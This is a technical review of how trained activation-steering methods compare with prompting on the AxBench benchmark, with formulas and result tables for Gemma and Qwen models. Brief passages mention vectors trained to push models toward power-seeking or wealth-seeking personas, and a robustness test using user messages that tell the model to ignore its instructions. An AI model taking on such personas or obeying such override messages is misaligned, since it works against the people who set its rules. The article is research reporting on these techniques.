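# Have trained steering methods caught up with prompting on AxBench?

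## What AxBench measures and how far ahead prompting was in January 2025

AxBench is a benchmark for methods that make a language model bring a chosen concept into its answers. Researchers at Stanford University released it in January 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. The methods range from prompting, which uses a plain written instruction, through several kinds of fine-tuning, to techniques that change the numbers inside the model while it runs. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reported that prompting beat every existing steering method, that fine-tuning came next, and that most of the techniques that change the model's internal numbers were far behind.

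This was awkward for interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside a model and had proposed steering techniques as a practical use of their findings. Until AxBench, there was no common test for comparing these techniques directly. Several groups have since trained stronger steering methods, and some report matching or beating prompting. How much weight these reports deserve depends on how the methods are scored.

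### Prompts, fine-tuning and steering vectors

Suppose someone wants a chatbot to bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, put such a chatbot online for 24 hours in May 2024. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), the chatbot would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll if a user asked how to spend $10. If asked for a love story, it would write about a car that cannot wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

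The obvious way to get this behaviour is to ask for it with a steering prompt, a written instruction to include the concept, placed before the user's request. In AxBench, another language model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, writes that instruction from the concept's label. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) follow the same procedure in *Steering LLMs?* and print a sample prompt about baseball. A similar prompt for the Golden Gate Bridge would begin by telling the model that it must always work the bridge into its responses.

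To fine-tune a model, a developer collects answers that mention the bridge and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, until such answers become likely. Adjusting all the weights takes a lot of computation, so many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that an input x that used to give x·W now gives x·W + x·A·B. A and B hold a tiny fraction as many numbers as W, and a developer can merge them into W after training.

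Activation steering leaves the weights alone. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for every token it carries a list of a few thousand numbers from layer to layer. These numbers are the activations. Many concepts seem to correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of such lists, and pushing the activations along a direction tends to bring out its concept. A steering vector is a fixed direction w that someone adds at one layer. If h is the activation of a token, the model carries on with

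h′ = h + α·w

where α is the steering factor, the number that sets the strength. With a small α the bridge hardly shows up. With a large one the answer drifts off the question, and after that the grammar goes.

Anthropic found its bridge direction with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a few directions in a very large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and one in Claude 3 Sonnet became active on mentions and pictures of the bridge. Anthropic turned that feature up, and stressed that this was different from adding a system prompt or fine-tuning.

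Low-rank representation fine-tuning (LoReFT) falls between these families. It edits the activations of only some prompt tokens, and each edit depends on the activation being edited. LoReFT measures the activation's position along a few learned directions and moves it to a new, learned position along those directions. Steering with a vector, by comparison, adds the same vector everywhere.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* that prompts are brittle and take a lot of trial and error, and that fine-tuning is costly and its results are hard to audit. A steering vector is a single direction that a researcher can inspect, strengthen, weaken or reverse. These are reasons to want steering to work, and AxBench tests whether it does.

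### From a concept label to a set of answers

The concepts in AxBench come from sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. The website Neuronpedia lists the features of these autoencoders with short labels, which language models wrote based on the text that activates each feature. A typical label is "terms related to online gambling and casinos". Some are vaguer, such as one about names and places in legal contexts, and few are as specific as the Golden Gate Bridge.

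AxBench's main dataset, Concept500, has four lists of 500 concepts, one each for layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Each list comes from that layer's autoencoder, so comparing two layers also means comparing two sets of concepts. Prompting doesn't act at any particular layer, yet it scores 0.698 on one of the Gemma-2-2B lists and 0.731 on the other. Some of that difference may be chance, and the rest must come from the concepts.

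Each concept has 144 training examples, written largely by gpt-4o-mini. Half of the answers contain the concept and half do not, and the two halves respond to different instructions. In the first half, the concept usually has nothing to do with the question, so the writing is strained. In one example from Wu and colleagues' later paper, the instruction is to list some of the minor houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire* and the concept is gambling. The answer likens House Tarly to a sound strategy in a table game and House Tyrell to chips on a roulette table. Another example explains a fixed asset in finance by way of proteins and enzymes. A set for the bridge would have 72 answers on various subjects with the bridge worked in. According to the benchmark's code page, Stanford NLP's *AxBench*, generating such data costs less than one cent per concept.

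The steering prompt uses none of these examples, but the trained methods depend on them, and a mismatch between the training and test instructions may have held those methods back. AxBench sorts its concepts into text, code and mathematics and draws the training instructions to match. A mathematical concept, for example, gets instructions from collections such as GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The test instructions, however, always come from Alpaca-Eval, a collection of everyday requests to a chatbot. Wu and colleagues noticed in the later paper that steering scores differ a good deal between the three genres. They suspect that the mismatch hurts methods that need training and does not affect prompting. If they are right, part of prompting's lead in January 2025 came from the training data and would shrink with better data.

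The test uses ten Alpaca-Eval instructions per concept. The steered model answers each instruction at 14 different steering factors, sampling at temperature 1.0 and stopping after at most 128 tokens (about 100 words). Each method therefore produces 140 answers per concept, or 70,000 for 500 concepts.

The limit of 128 tokens affects the scores. When Wu and colleagues let prompted Gemma models write longer answers, steering scores rose with length for almost every model and were highest on average at 768 tokens. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) also found that the language model that rates the answers tends to favour long ones, but kept the old limit to make its results comparable with earlier ones. The original AxBench scores were all measured at 128 tokens, so they are not directly comparable with scores at 768.

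### The steering score and the choice of factor

A language model, again gpt-4o-mini, acts as the judge. It gives each answer three ratings, and each rating is 0, 1 or 2. The first is for how well the answer incorporates the concept, the second for whether it responds to the instruction, and the third for fluency. (Doubts about this judge belong further on.) The steering score of the answer is the harmonic mean of the three:

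steering score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 has a harmonic mean of 1.5, because the reciprocals (0.5, 1 and 0.5) add up to 2, and 3 ÷ 2 is 1.5. The ordinary average would be 1.67. A weak rating lowers the harmonic mean more than the ordinary average, and any zero makes the whole score 0.

In the bridge example, an answer scores above 0 overall only if it scores above 0 on all three ratings. Sensible advice on how to spend $10 that never mentions the bridge gets 0 for the concept, and fluent praise of the bridge that ignores the $10 gets 0 for the instruction, so both get 0 overall. An answer that suggests driving across the bridge and spending the money on the toll would score fairly well.

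With ratings of 0, 1 and 2, a single answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. A method's published score is the plain average over many answers. A method that averages 0.63 must therefore have scored 0 on at least 37 per cent of its answers, and on more than that if any answer scored above 1. A method that averages 1.075 must have scored above 0 on at least 54 per cent. So most of the difference between 0.6 and 1.1 on AxBench could come from how often a method fails outright.

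A steering vector can be scored only after someone sets its factor, and the right factor varies from concept to concept. With a vector for the bridge, for example, the answer to a question might leave the bridge out at a low factor, get ratings of 0, 2 and 2, and score 0. At a medium factor, it might mention the bridge in passing while staying on the subject, get 1, 2 and 2, and score 1.5. At a high factor, the model might write "bridge" over and over and score 0 again. Wu and colleagues give a real example of such overshooting. Asked which herbs can be dried, with positive sentiment as the concept and a factor of 40, the model produced many commas with "joyful" and "delightful" scattered among them.

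AxBench selects a factor for each concept by splitting the concept's ten instructions into two groups of five. It computes the average steering score at each of the 14 factors on the first group, picks the factor with the highest average, and reports the score at that factor on the second group. Because a factor can score highest by luck on only five answers, using separate instructions for the reported score keeps that luck from inflating it.

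Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench differently, as choosing one factor and applying it to all features. That seems to be a misreading, because in Wu and colleagues' account of the original protocol, the split happens within each concept's own ten instructions. Selection per concept helps steering, since every concept gets its own strength, picked by the same judge that gives the final score. A steering prompt has no strength to set and gets no comparable tuning. Selection per concept also takes extra work, because the model has to generate 70 answers and the judge has to give 210 ratings before anyone can use the vector for a new concept.

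### DiffMean and ReFT-r1

Two of the steering methods in AxBench come up again and again as points of comparison. The first is DiffMean, short for difference in means, and it is about as simple as a steering method can be. The researcher runs the model over the training examples and records the activations at the chosen layer. The vector is the average over the tokens of the examples that contain the concept, minus the average over the tokens of those that do not:

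w = mean(h, with the concept) − mean(h, without it)

If each token had only two numbers, the texts about the bridge might average (3, 1) and the others (1, 1). The vector is then (2, 0), and a steering factor of 0.5 adds (1, 0) to every token. The method involves no training in the usual sense, since it doesn't adjust anything step by step, and it takes very little compute.

AxBench also tests how well methods recognise concepts in text, and DiffMean is excellent at this. The measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than a text without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. DiffMean comes first on Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, the benchmark's official results page, with an average of 0.942. A linear probe, which is the direction a simple classifier learns to tell the two kinds of text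 apart, follows at 0.940. As steering vectors, DiffMean and the probe have average steering scores of 0.239 and 0.098.

A direction can separate texts about the bridge from other texts almost perfectly and still have almost no useful effect when added to the activations. This can happen because DiffMean computes the direction only from existing text, without checking what the model writes once the vector is added. The obvious remedy is to train the vector on that output.

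AxBench introduces its own method, ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation fine-tuning), which learns a single vector w for both detecting a concept and steering towards it. Each training example goes through the following steps.

1. For every token i, take the reading aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ·w). It is large where the activation points along w, and zero where it points away.
2. Average the k largest readings in the text. Call the result s.
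3. Change every token's activation at that layer to hᵢ′ = hᵢ + s·w, and let the model carry on from there.
4. Adjust w so as to lower the loss:

loss = −Σ log P(next token of the example answer, given the edit) + λ·Σ aᵢ (over the tokens outside the top k)

If the readings on four tokens are 4, 2, 0.5 and 0, and k is 2, then s is 3. Every token gets 3·w added to it, and the penalty is λ × 0.5.

The first term of the loss is the language-modelling objective, which falls as the edit makes the example answers, with their strained references to the bridge, more probable. DiffMean has no such check on the output. The second term, weighted by λ, pushes the smaller readings towards zero so that w responds to only a few informative tokens. After training, the user no longer needs s and applies w like any other steering vector, adding it with a steering factor as h + α·w.

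On detection ReFT-r1 is practically level with DiffMean, at 0.938. On steering its average is 0.543, more than twice as high.

### The scores of January 2025

The table gives the steering scores of the original methods on all four lists. LoReFT and LoRA act on four layers at once, so for them the columns differ only in the list of concepts.

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
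|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering prompt | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| LAT | 0.127 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 |
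| PCA | 0.105 | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

The SAE row uses the autoencoder feature that the label came from, and SAE-A uses the feature that best detects the concept in the training examples. LAT (linear artificial tomography) and PCA (principal component analysis) are two ways of finding a main direction of variation in the activations. The figures in the steering table on Stanford NLP's results page are steering scores from 0 to 2, although the table is headed "win rate". The prompt's scores on the 9B model exceed 1, which is impossible for a win rate.

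On the small model, prompting does not clearly beat every other method. LoReFT roughly ties with it, scoring 0.003 higher on one concept list and 0.009 lower on the other. ReFT-r1 is also close at layer 10, scoring 0.633 against prompting's 0.698.

Prompting has a larger lead on Gemma-2-9B. At layer 20 the prompt scores 1.075, LoReFT 0.777, ReFT-r1 0.630, LoRA 0.602 and DiffMean 0.322. At layer 31 ReFT-r1 drops to 0.401, against 1.072 for the prompt. Across the settings tested, ReFT-r1, the best single-vector method, trailed the prompt by 0.065 to 0.671.

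The gap opened because prompting improved with model size. Its score rose by about 0.35 from the 2B model to the 9B model, while ReFT-r1's best result stayed at 0.63. A plausible reason is that the larger model is better at following instructions, and a steering prompt is an instruction. A vector trained on 144 short texts got no such benefit in these runs. These results suggested that the gap would grow with still larger models, so model size is one of the first things to check in later results.

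The layer also matters for the vectors. ReFT-r1 and DiffMean both score lower at the later layer in each model, and DiffMean's score roughly halves on the 9B model. This may be because an edit late in the network leaves fewer layers to turn it into a sensible sentence. The lists of concepts also change between columns, but LoReFT's scores barely differ between the two lists for the same model. The concepts at layer 31 therefore do not seem much harder in themselves, and the change of list probably does not explain the whole drop.

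The scores for LoRA and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may understate what those methods can do. LoRA scores below ReFT-r1 at layer 20 of the 9B model, which is surprising because it trains many more parameters. Wu and colleagues later got higher LoRA scores on the 2B lists by tuning it again, and on the 9B lists only by changing the training objective. Jørgensen and Hansen attribute much of the weak SAE result to poor feature labels. With features they selected and labelled from tagged forum posts, SAEs came near the LoRA score but still fell short of prompting.

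Jørgensen and Hansen also write that the prompt can look like an unfair baseline, since the model's makers trained the model to follow instructions. This objection matters if the question is whether a direction inside the model really corresponds to a concept, because losing to a prompt is weak evidence against that. It doesn't matter to someone who just wants a chatbot to talk about bridges and can use whatever works. AxBench scores measure this practical success, and a later method can catch up with prompting in that sense.

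### The share of the gap closed

Raw scores are hard to compare across settings in which the prompt is at 0.7 in one and at 1.1 in another. A simple way round this is to take the distance between the prompt and ReFT-r1, the best steering method of January 2025, and see how much of it a new method covers on the same model and layer:

share of the gap closed = (new method − ReFT-r1) ÷ (prompt − ReFT-r1)

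LoReFT scores higher than ReFT-r1 in every column, but Wu and colleagues counted it as fine-tuning, so ReFT-r1 is the natural starting point for measuring how much of the gap to prompting a new steering method has closed. To use invented scores, if prompting gets 1.0, ReFT-r1 0.6 and the new method 0.8, the new method has closed 0.2 of the 0.4 gap, or 50 per cent. A score of 1.1 would give 125 per cent, because the method would have overtaken prompting, and a score of 0.5 would give minus 25 per cent, because it would have fallen below ReFT-r1.

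The share is less reliable when the starting gap is small. On the 2B model at layer 10 the gap is 0.065, so a gain of only 0.02 counts as 31 per cent, and differences of that size can easily be noise. When Wu and colleagues repeated runs with identical settings and different random seeds, the best steering scores differed by up to 0.05. They were checking tuning with just three concepts, and an average over 500 concepts should be steadier. But if a score did shift by 0.05, the share would move by 77 percentage points at layer 10 of the 2B model, compared with 11 at layer 20 of the 9B model, where the gap is 0.445.

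At layer 10 of the 2B model, LoReFT scores 0.068 higher than ReFT-r1, which closes 105 per cent of the gap between ReFT-r1 and prompting. At layer 20 of the 9B model, it scores 0.147 higher but closes only 33 per cent of the gap, because the gap there is much larger.

A weak starting point also distorts the share. On the 9B model, LoReFT scores 0.777 at layer 20 and 0.764 at layer 31, and the prompt's score barely changes. Yet the share of the gap that LoReFT closes rises from 33 to 54 per cent, because ReFT-r1 did so badly at layer 31. The share is most informative at layer 20 of the 9B model, where the gap is wide and ReFT-r1 had its best score for that model, but even there readers also need the raw score.

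## RePS: steering vectors trained on preferences, from 2B to 27B parameters

Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS) changes how researchers train steering vectors. The vector is still one direction added at one layer, as it was in January 2025. Wu and colleagues introduced RePS later that year and tested it on four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. On Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, a RePS vector scores 0.892, which closes 59 per cent of the gap between ReFT-r1 (0.630) and the steering prompt (1.075).

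Developers usually finish training a chatbot on pairs of answers, making the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The trained steering methods in AxBench learned only to reproduce example answers. Wu and colleagues suspected that this made the vectors less effective, so they trained vectors on pairs.

### Pairs of answers and the BiPO method

AxBench's training data contained no such pairs, because the answers with the concept and the answers without it responded to different instructions. Wu and colleagues added an ordinary answer to each of the 72 instructions that already had an answer with the concept. For the question about minor houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, the pair consists of the text full of casino comparisons and a plain list from House Martell to House Bracken. Below, x is the instruction, yᶜ is the answer with the concept and y is the ordinary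 answer.

An earlier method, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), had already trained vectors on preference pairs. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* after finding that vectors computed from average activations, much as in DiffMean, often failed to change what a model wrote. In one test, they asked Llama-2-7B whether to keep some buried gold secret, inserted the choice to keep it secret, and added a vector meant to encourage wealth-seeking. The model still recommended honesty. BiPO instead trains the vector directly on the probabilities of whole answers. They used it for personas such as power-seeking, and for truthfulness, hallucination and resistance to jailbreaks.

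BiPO adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of fine-tuning chatbots on pairs. Write p for the probability of an answer with the vector added and p₀ for its probability in the unsteered model, which serves as the reference model. BiPO then minimises

shift = log [p(yᶜ) ÷ p₀(yᶜ)] − log [p(y) ÷ p₀(y)]

loss = −log σ(d·β·shift)

The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The sign d is randomly +1 or −1. When d is −1, the model runs with the vector subtracted and the loss rewards the ordinary answer, so that the reversed vector comes to represent the opposite behaviour.

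Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the reference model (the unsteered model) assigns a log-probability of −40 to a plain answer about how to spend $10, and −100 to an answer that brings in the Golden Gate Bridge. If the vector closes 50 of that 60-point gap, β·shift is 5 and the loss is 0.007, so further training can barely reduce it. But the remaining gap of 10 still makes the bridge answer about 22,000 times less likely than the plain one. This hardly matters for a mild change of tone, because the two answers start with similar log-probabilities. Wu and colleagues think that BiPO fails at drastic steering because its loss depends on the reference model in this way, and RePS removes this dependence.

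### The two halves of the RePS objective

RePS also runs the model in two ways, once with the concept brought out and once with it removed. In the positive half, the model runs with α·w added to its activations, and the objective compares the two answers:

Δ⁺ = β⁺ · [log p(yᶜ) ÷ |yᶜ|] − log p(y) ÷ |y|

β⁺ = max(log p₀(y) − log p₀(yᶜ), 1)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. Dividing by it keeps long answers from being penalized for their length. Wu and colleagues took this step from SimPO, a method for training chatbots on preference pairs without a reference model. The weight β⁺ is large when the unsteered model assigns the concept answer a low probability. Because β⁺ depends on the unsteered model, the method is not strictly "reference-free", but β⁺ is only a fixed multiplier for each pair.

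The negative half removes the concept instead of reversing it. BiPO subtracts the whole vector, whereas RePS takes out only the part of each activation that points along w:

h′ = h − [max(0, h·w) ÷ ‖w‖²] · w

With w = (2, 0) and an activation of (3, 1), h·w is 6 and ‖w‖² is 4, so the edit removes 1.5·w and leaves (0, 1). An activation of (−3, 1) stays as it is. This seems the more natural choice for concepts like the bridge, since an answer that doesn't mention the bridge is not the opposite of one that does. With the concept removed, the ordinary answer should win:

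Δ⁻ = β⁻ · [log p(y) ÷ |y|] − log p(yᶜ) ÷ |yᶜ|

β⁻ = max(log p₀(yᶜ) − log p₀(y), 1)

loss = −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

In the invented example, suppose both answers have 50 tokens. Their average log-probabilities per token are −2 for the bridge answer and −0.8 for the plain one, β⁺ is 60, and Δ⁺ is about −119 before training. That far below zero, −log σ(Δ⁺) is almost a straight line, so the loss falls by 60 for each unit increase in the bridge answer's average and by 1 for each unit decrease in the plain answer's.

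So for an unlikely concept, the positive half of RePS behaves almost like the old language-modelling objective, with a slight push against the ordinary answer. The negative half pulls even more weakly, because β⁻ is 1 and Δ⁻ starts at 1.2, which already has the desired sign. The negative half still seems to help, since Wu and colleagues tried training without it and abandoned that approach after comparing scores.

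Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues found that RePS and the language-modelling objective produce vectors that point in similar directions for the same concept. The two kinds of vector behave differently when they are too strong. The example in which the model wrote little but commas, "joyful" and "delightful" came from a language-modelling vector at a factor of 40. A RePS vector for the same concept at the same factor produced run-on phrases about joyous gatherings and shining moments, which were no better as an answer about drying herbs. Language-modelling vectors are better than RePS vectors at detecting concepts in text.

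Wu and colleagues also trained LoRA and LoReFT with RePS. In both, the factor α multiplies the trained edit, and a negative α replaces the removal step.

### Drawing the steering factor at random during training

Second, Wu and colleagues vary the steering factor during training. Researchers had usually trained a vector at a factor of 1 and looked for a better factor afterwards. One training step in the new method goes as follows.

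1. Take a small batch of pairs and draw a factor α at random, for Gemma 2 from the ten values 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20.
2. Run the model on both answers with α·w added, and compute Δ⁺.
3. Run it on both answers with the direction w removed, and compute Δ⁻.
4. Adjust w so as to lower the loss.

The reason is that an edit only has an effect if α·w is roughly as long as the activations it changes, and activations grow from layer to layer. The optimiser changes each number in w by a similar small amount at every step, whatever the factor, so the same change in w moves the activations ten times as far at a factor of 10 as at a factor of 1. This matters because the training runs are short. A RePS vector on Gemma-2-9B trains for 216 steps, which is 18 passes through 72 pairs in batches of 6.

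Wu and colleagues found that steering scores varied far more between tuning runs without random factors. The range of factors still has to suit the model. They used factors from 20 to 200 for Gemma 3. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reports that RePS vectors trained on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B scored about 0.555 with factors from 60 to 600 and 0.947 with factors from 20 to 200.

### Scores on four Gemma models

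The table gives steering scores for the vectors and for LoRA and LoReFT trained with RePS. The vectors trained with the language-modelling objective also used random factors during training. For LoRA and LoReFT, the layer in the heading only identifies the list of concepts.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B, layer 22 | 27B, layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
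| Steering prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Vector, language modelling | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector, BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | – | – |

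On the smallest model, all three RePS-trained methods beat the prompt at layer 10. LoRA scores highest, at 0.798 against the prompt's 0.698. At layer 20, LoRA and LoReFT beat the prompt again, but the steering vector scores 0.125 below it.

No other method in the table scores as high as prompting on models of 9B parameters or more. The steering vector comes closest at layer 20 of the 9B model and on both Gemma 3 models. At layer 31 of the 9B model, it closes only 33 per cent of the gap. This may be partly because Wu and colleagues tuned the 9B settings on layers 16, 20 and 24, then reused them at layer 31. They also tuned the 2B settings on layers 7, 9 and 10, then reused them at layer 20.

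LoRA and LoReFT lose their advantage as the models grow. LoRA falls from 114 per cent of the prompt's score on the first 2B list to 63 per cent on the 27B model, and LoReFT falls to 28 per cent. Both methods might still work on large models. Wu and colleagues report that a wider search might raise both scores, and that LoReFT would have needed an impractical number of tuning runs to do reasonably well at 27B. LoRA also scores lower than the vector on the larger models under the language-modelling objective, so RePS is not the cause of its lower scores.

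At NeurIPS 2025, Wu and colleagues presented RePS as making representation steering "competitive with prompting". In the Stanford NLP Group's *On representation steering* (2025), Wu wrote instead that vectors, LoRA and ReFT had narrowed the gap but still lagged behind prompting on AxBench. The second description fits the scores better for every model above 2B.

### How much of the gain comes from preferences

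On the 9B model at layer 20, RePS scores 0.262 higher than ReFT-r1. A vector trained on the plain language-modelling objective, with random factors, already scores 0.788 there. That accounts for 0.158 of the gain, or 60 per cent, without using pairs of answers. The preference objective added the other 0.104.

Random factors probably explain much of that first 0.158, but Wu and colleagues also retuned the settings, and their vector lacks ReFT-r1's concept-detection penalty. Scores collected in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* suggest how much the factor matters. A plainer vector, trained with a language-modelling loss at a fixed factor of 1, gets 0.072 on the 2B model at layer 10 and 0.024 on the 9B model at layer 20. With random factors and new tuning, the scores are 0.663 and 0.788. This problem may have affected ReFT-r1 less because that method scales its edit by the strength of the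 concept in each training text, so it never trained at a strength of exactly 1.

The same point weakens the case against BiPO. Wu and colleagues trained BiPO vectors at a fixed factor of 1, but RePS vectors at random factors of up to 20. BiPO's scores of 0.199 and 0.217 are far below RePS's 0.756 and 0.892, but well above the 0.072 and 0.024 of the language-modelling vector, which was also trained at a factor of 1. The arithmetic above shows that the explanation based on the reference model makes sense, but these runs do not test it separately from the choice of factor. The obvious check would be to train a BiPO vector with larger factors.

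Wu and colleagues also cite evidence from Google's Gemini models that BiPO does less well on production-sized models. Alex Turner, Mark Kurzeja and colleagues had trained BiPO-style vectors to make Gemini's answers more truthful. On the first version of Gemini 1.5, the vectors raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by more than 10 per cent. On the second version, the vectors did not beat the comparison prompts, which had become much stronger, and the project ended. This result shows prompts improving with a newer model, much as in AxBench, but it is weak evidence that the BiPO objective itself breaks down at scale. Researchers have continued to use BiPO on large models for milder changes of behaviour. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), for instance, uses BiPO vectors to make the 70B version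 of Llama 3.1 more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user.

On the larger Gemma models, the preference objective adds only 0.011 at 12B and 0.041 at 27B. Both results are averages over 100 concepts. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reports a standard deviation between concepts of about 0.36 for RePS vectors on two other models, which would give these averages a standard error of about 0.036. Both objectives were tested on the same concepts, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than that standard error implies, but a difference of 0.011 is still negligible.

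Wu and colleagues suggest that the gap between the two objectives narrowed on Gemma 3 because their larger search for good settings raised the scores of both. They had also improved the training data by replacing the code and mathematics instructions that did not match the test. If the preference objective mainly makes up for poor data or settings, its advantage should be larger where those are worse. The result on Qwen2.5-32B roughly fits this explanation. With the original data and a smaller search, the RePS vector scored 0.947 and the language-modelling vector 0.798, the largest difference of all. But this is only one run on a different family of models, so the explanation remains a guess.

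### The gap on larger models

The January 2025 scores suggested that the gap would widen with model size. In absolute terms it does widen with RePS, from 0.183 on the 9B model (at layer 20) to 0.256 on the 12B model and 0.278 on the 27B model. But RePS vectors, unlike ReFT-r1, improve as the model grows, and they get a nearly constant share of the prompt's score, at 83, 83 and 82 per cent respectively.

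The step from 9B to 12B is hard to interpret because so much changed besides size. The model family went from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, the training data improved, Wu and colleagues searched seven layers for the best one, and the models could write up to 768 tokens instead of 128. Between 12B and 27B, the concepts, data and answer length stay the same, and the vector's shortfall against the prompt grows by 0.022, too little to count as a trend. The Gemma scores suggest that beyond 9B the vector still scores below the prompt, but the gap does not clearly widen.

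The vector does better on Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model in these comparisons. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reports scores of 1.060 for the prompt and 0.947 for the RePS vector on 100 concepts, at the old limit of 128 tokens. The vector therefore reaches 89 per cent of the prompt's score, and the gap of 0.113 is smaller than on Gemma-2-9B at the same limit. The prompt scored no higher on the larger model. Perhaps 128 tokens are too few for a capable model to benefit fully from a prompt, in which case the short limit favours the vector. All of these models are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so the comparison could turn out differently on those systems.

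The same researchers reran RePS on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20 to see how stable the score of 0.892 was. Over ten random splits of each concept's test instructions, the score averaged 0.877 and ranged from 0.831 to 0.906, so the original score is plausible but slightly lucky. As a share of the gap, the rerun scores average 56 per cent and range from 45 to 62 per cent.

They also computed the vector's score using, for each concept, the factor that did best across all ten instructions. The score rises to 1.022 on Gemma-2-9B and to 1.138 on Qwen2.5-32B, which is higher than the prompt's 1.060. Luck inflates these figures, but they suggest that some of the remaining shortfall comes from choosing the factor based on five noisy answers, not from the vector's direction. Training the factor together with the vector is one way to avoid that search.

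RePS also trails prompting on the 9B model in a test outside AxBench. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested it on SteerEval, a set of targets for personality, sentiment and language. Each target comes at three levels of detail. For example, the model should sound enthusiastic at the broadest level and use the word "hooray" at the finest. A different judge, gpt-4.1-mini, rates answers from 0 to 4. On Gemma-2-9B the RePS vector averages 2.56 and a plain prompt 3.10, so the vector again gets 83 per cent of the prompt's score. On Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B it gets about three quarters.

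The results differ sharply between levels, which the averages don't show. On the broadest targets for Gemma-2-9B, the RePS vector scores 3.02, the prompt 2.96, and DiffMean, which involves almost no training, 3.00. On the finest targets, the prompt scores 3.12, the RePS vector 1.92 and DiffMean 0.09. So a vector can match a prompt at setting a general tone, and hardly needs the extra training to do it. Preference training helps a great deal when the target is a particular word or phrase, but the prompt is still far better. Many AxBench concepts are closer to the fine end, which may be one reason DiffMean does so badly on that benchmark.

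### Costs, and the use of vectors to keep a concept out

A RePS vector needs 72 pairs of answers per concept. Wu and colleagues report that training one takes five to eight minutes on a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, 500 concepts take about 42 to 67 hours. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reports that, on Gemma-2-2B, a language-modelling vector takes about a minute and a half to train and a preference-trained one up to eight minutes. These times exclude the search for each concept's steering factor. Generating a steering prompt takes one request to gpt-4o-mini.

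To find good training settings for Gemma 2, Wu and colleagues tried 24 combinations of batch size, learning rate, number of passes and dropout at each of three layers, or 72 runs for every pairing of a method with an objective. For the vectors on Gemma 3, they tried seven layers, or 168 runs. The whole search took about 1,000 runs. To limit computation, they judged the settings on only three concepts: gambling, biochemical compounds, and names and places in legal contexts. They chose these by training RePS vectors for ten sampled concepts and keeping the three whose scores best tracked the average. This could favour RePS slightly, since they did not repeat the selection for the other objectives. All main results come from a single random seed.

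The RePS paper also tested three ways to improve the vectors further with little extra effort, but none helped much: varying the strength from token to token, switching the edit off partway through an answer, and having another language model write new training examples for the cases that went wrong.

Once trained, a steering vector saves little memory over a prompt in long conversations. Stanford NLP Group estimated that a steering prompt of 50 to 400 tokens adds less than 5 per cent to the memory a model uses for its context once that context reaches a few thousand tokens, and less than 1 per cent beyond 16,000.

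Vectors have a clearer advantage in suppressing a concept when users try to override the rule against it. Wu and colleagues applied the vectors with negative factors and scored answers for the absence of the concept. Without adversarial prompts, an instruction to avoid the concept works better, scoring 1.258 on the 27B model against 1.031 for the RePS vector. They then tested 20 formatting and language rules, such as a ban on emojis, with user messages that told the model to ignore the instruction. With the instruction placed before the user's message, the prompt scored 0.275 on the 27B model and the vector scored 0.734.

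## HyperSteer and flow-based steering: concepts the method was never trained on

A steering prompt works for a new concept almost at once, whereas a RePS vector needs new pairs of answers, a training run and a search for a steering factor. Even if RePS vectors scored as well as prompts, they would still be inconvenient for anyone who often needs new ones.

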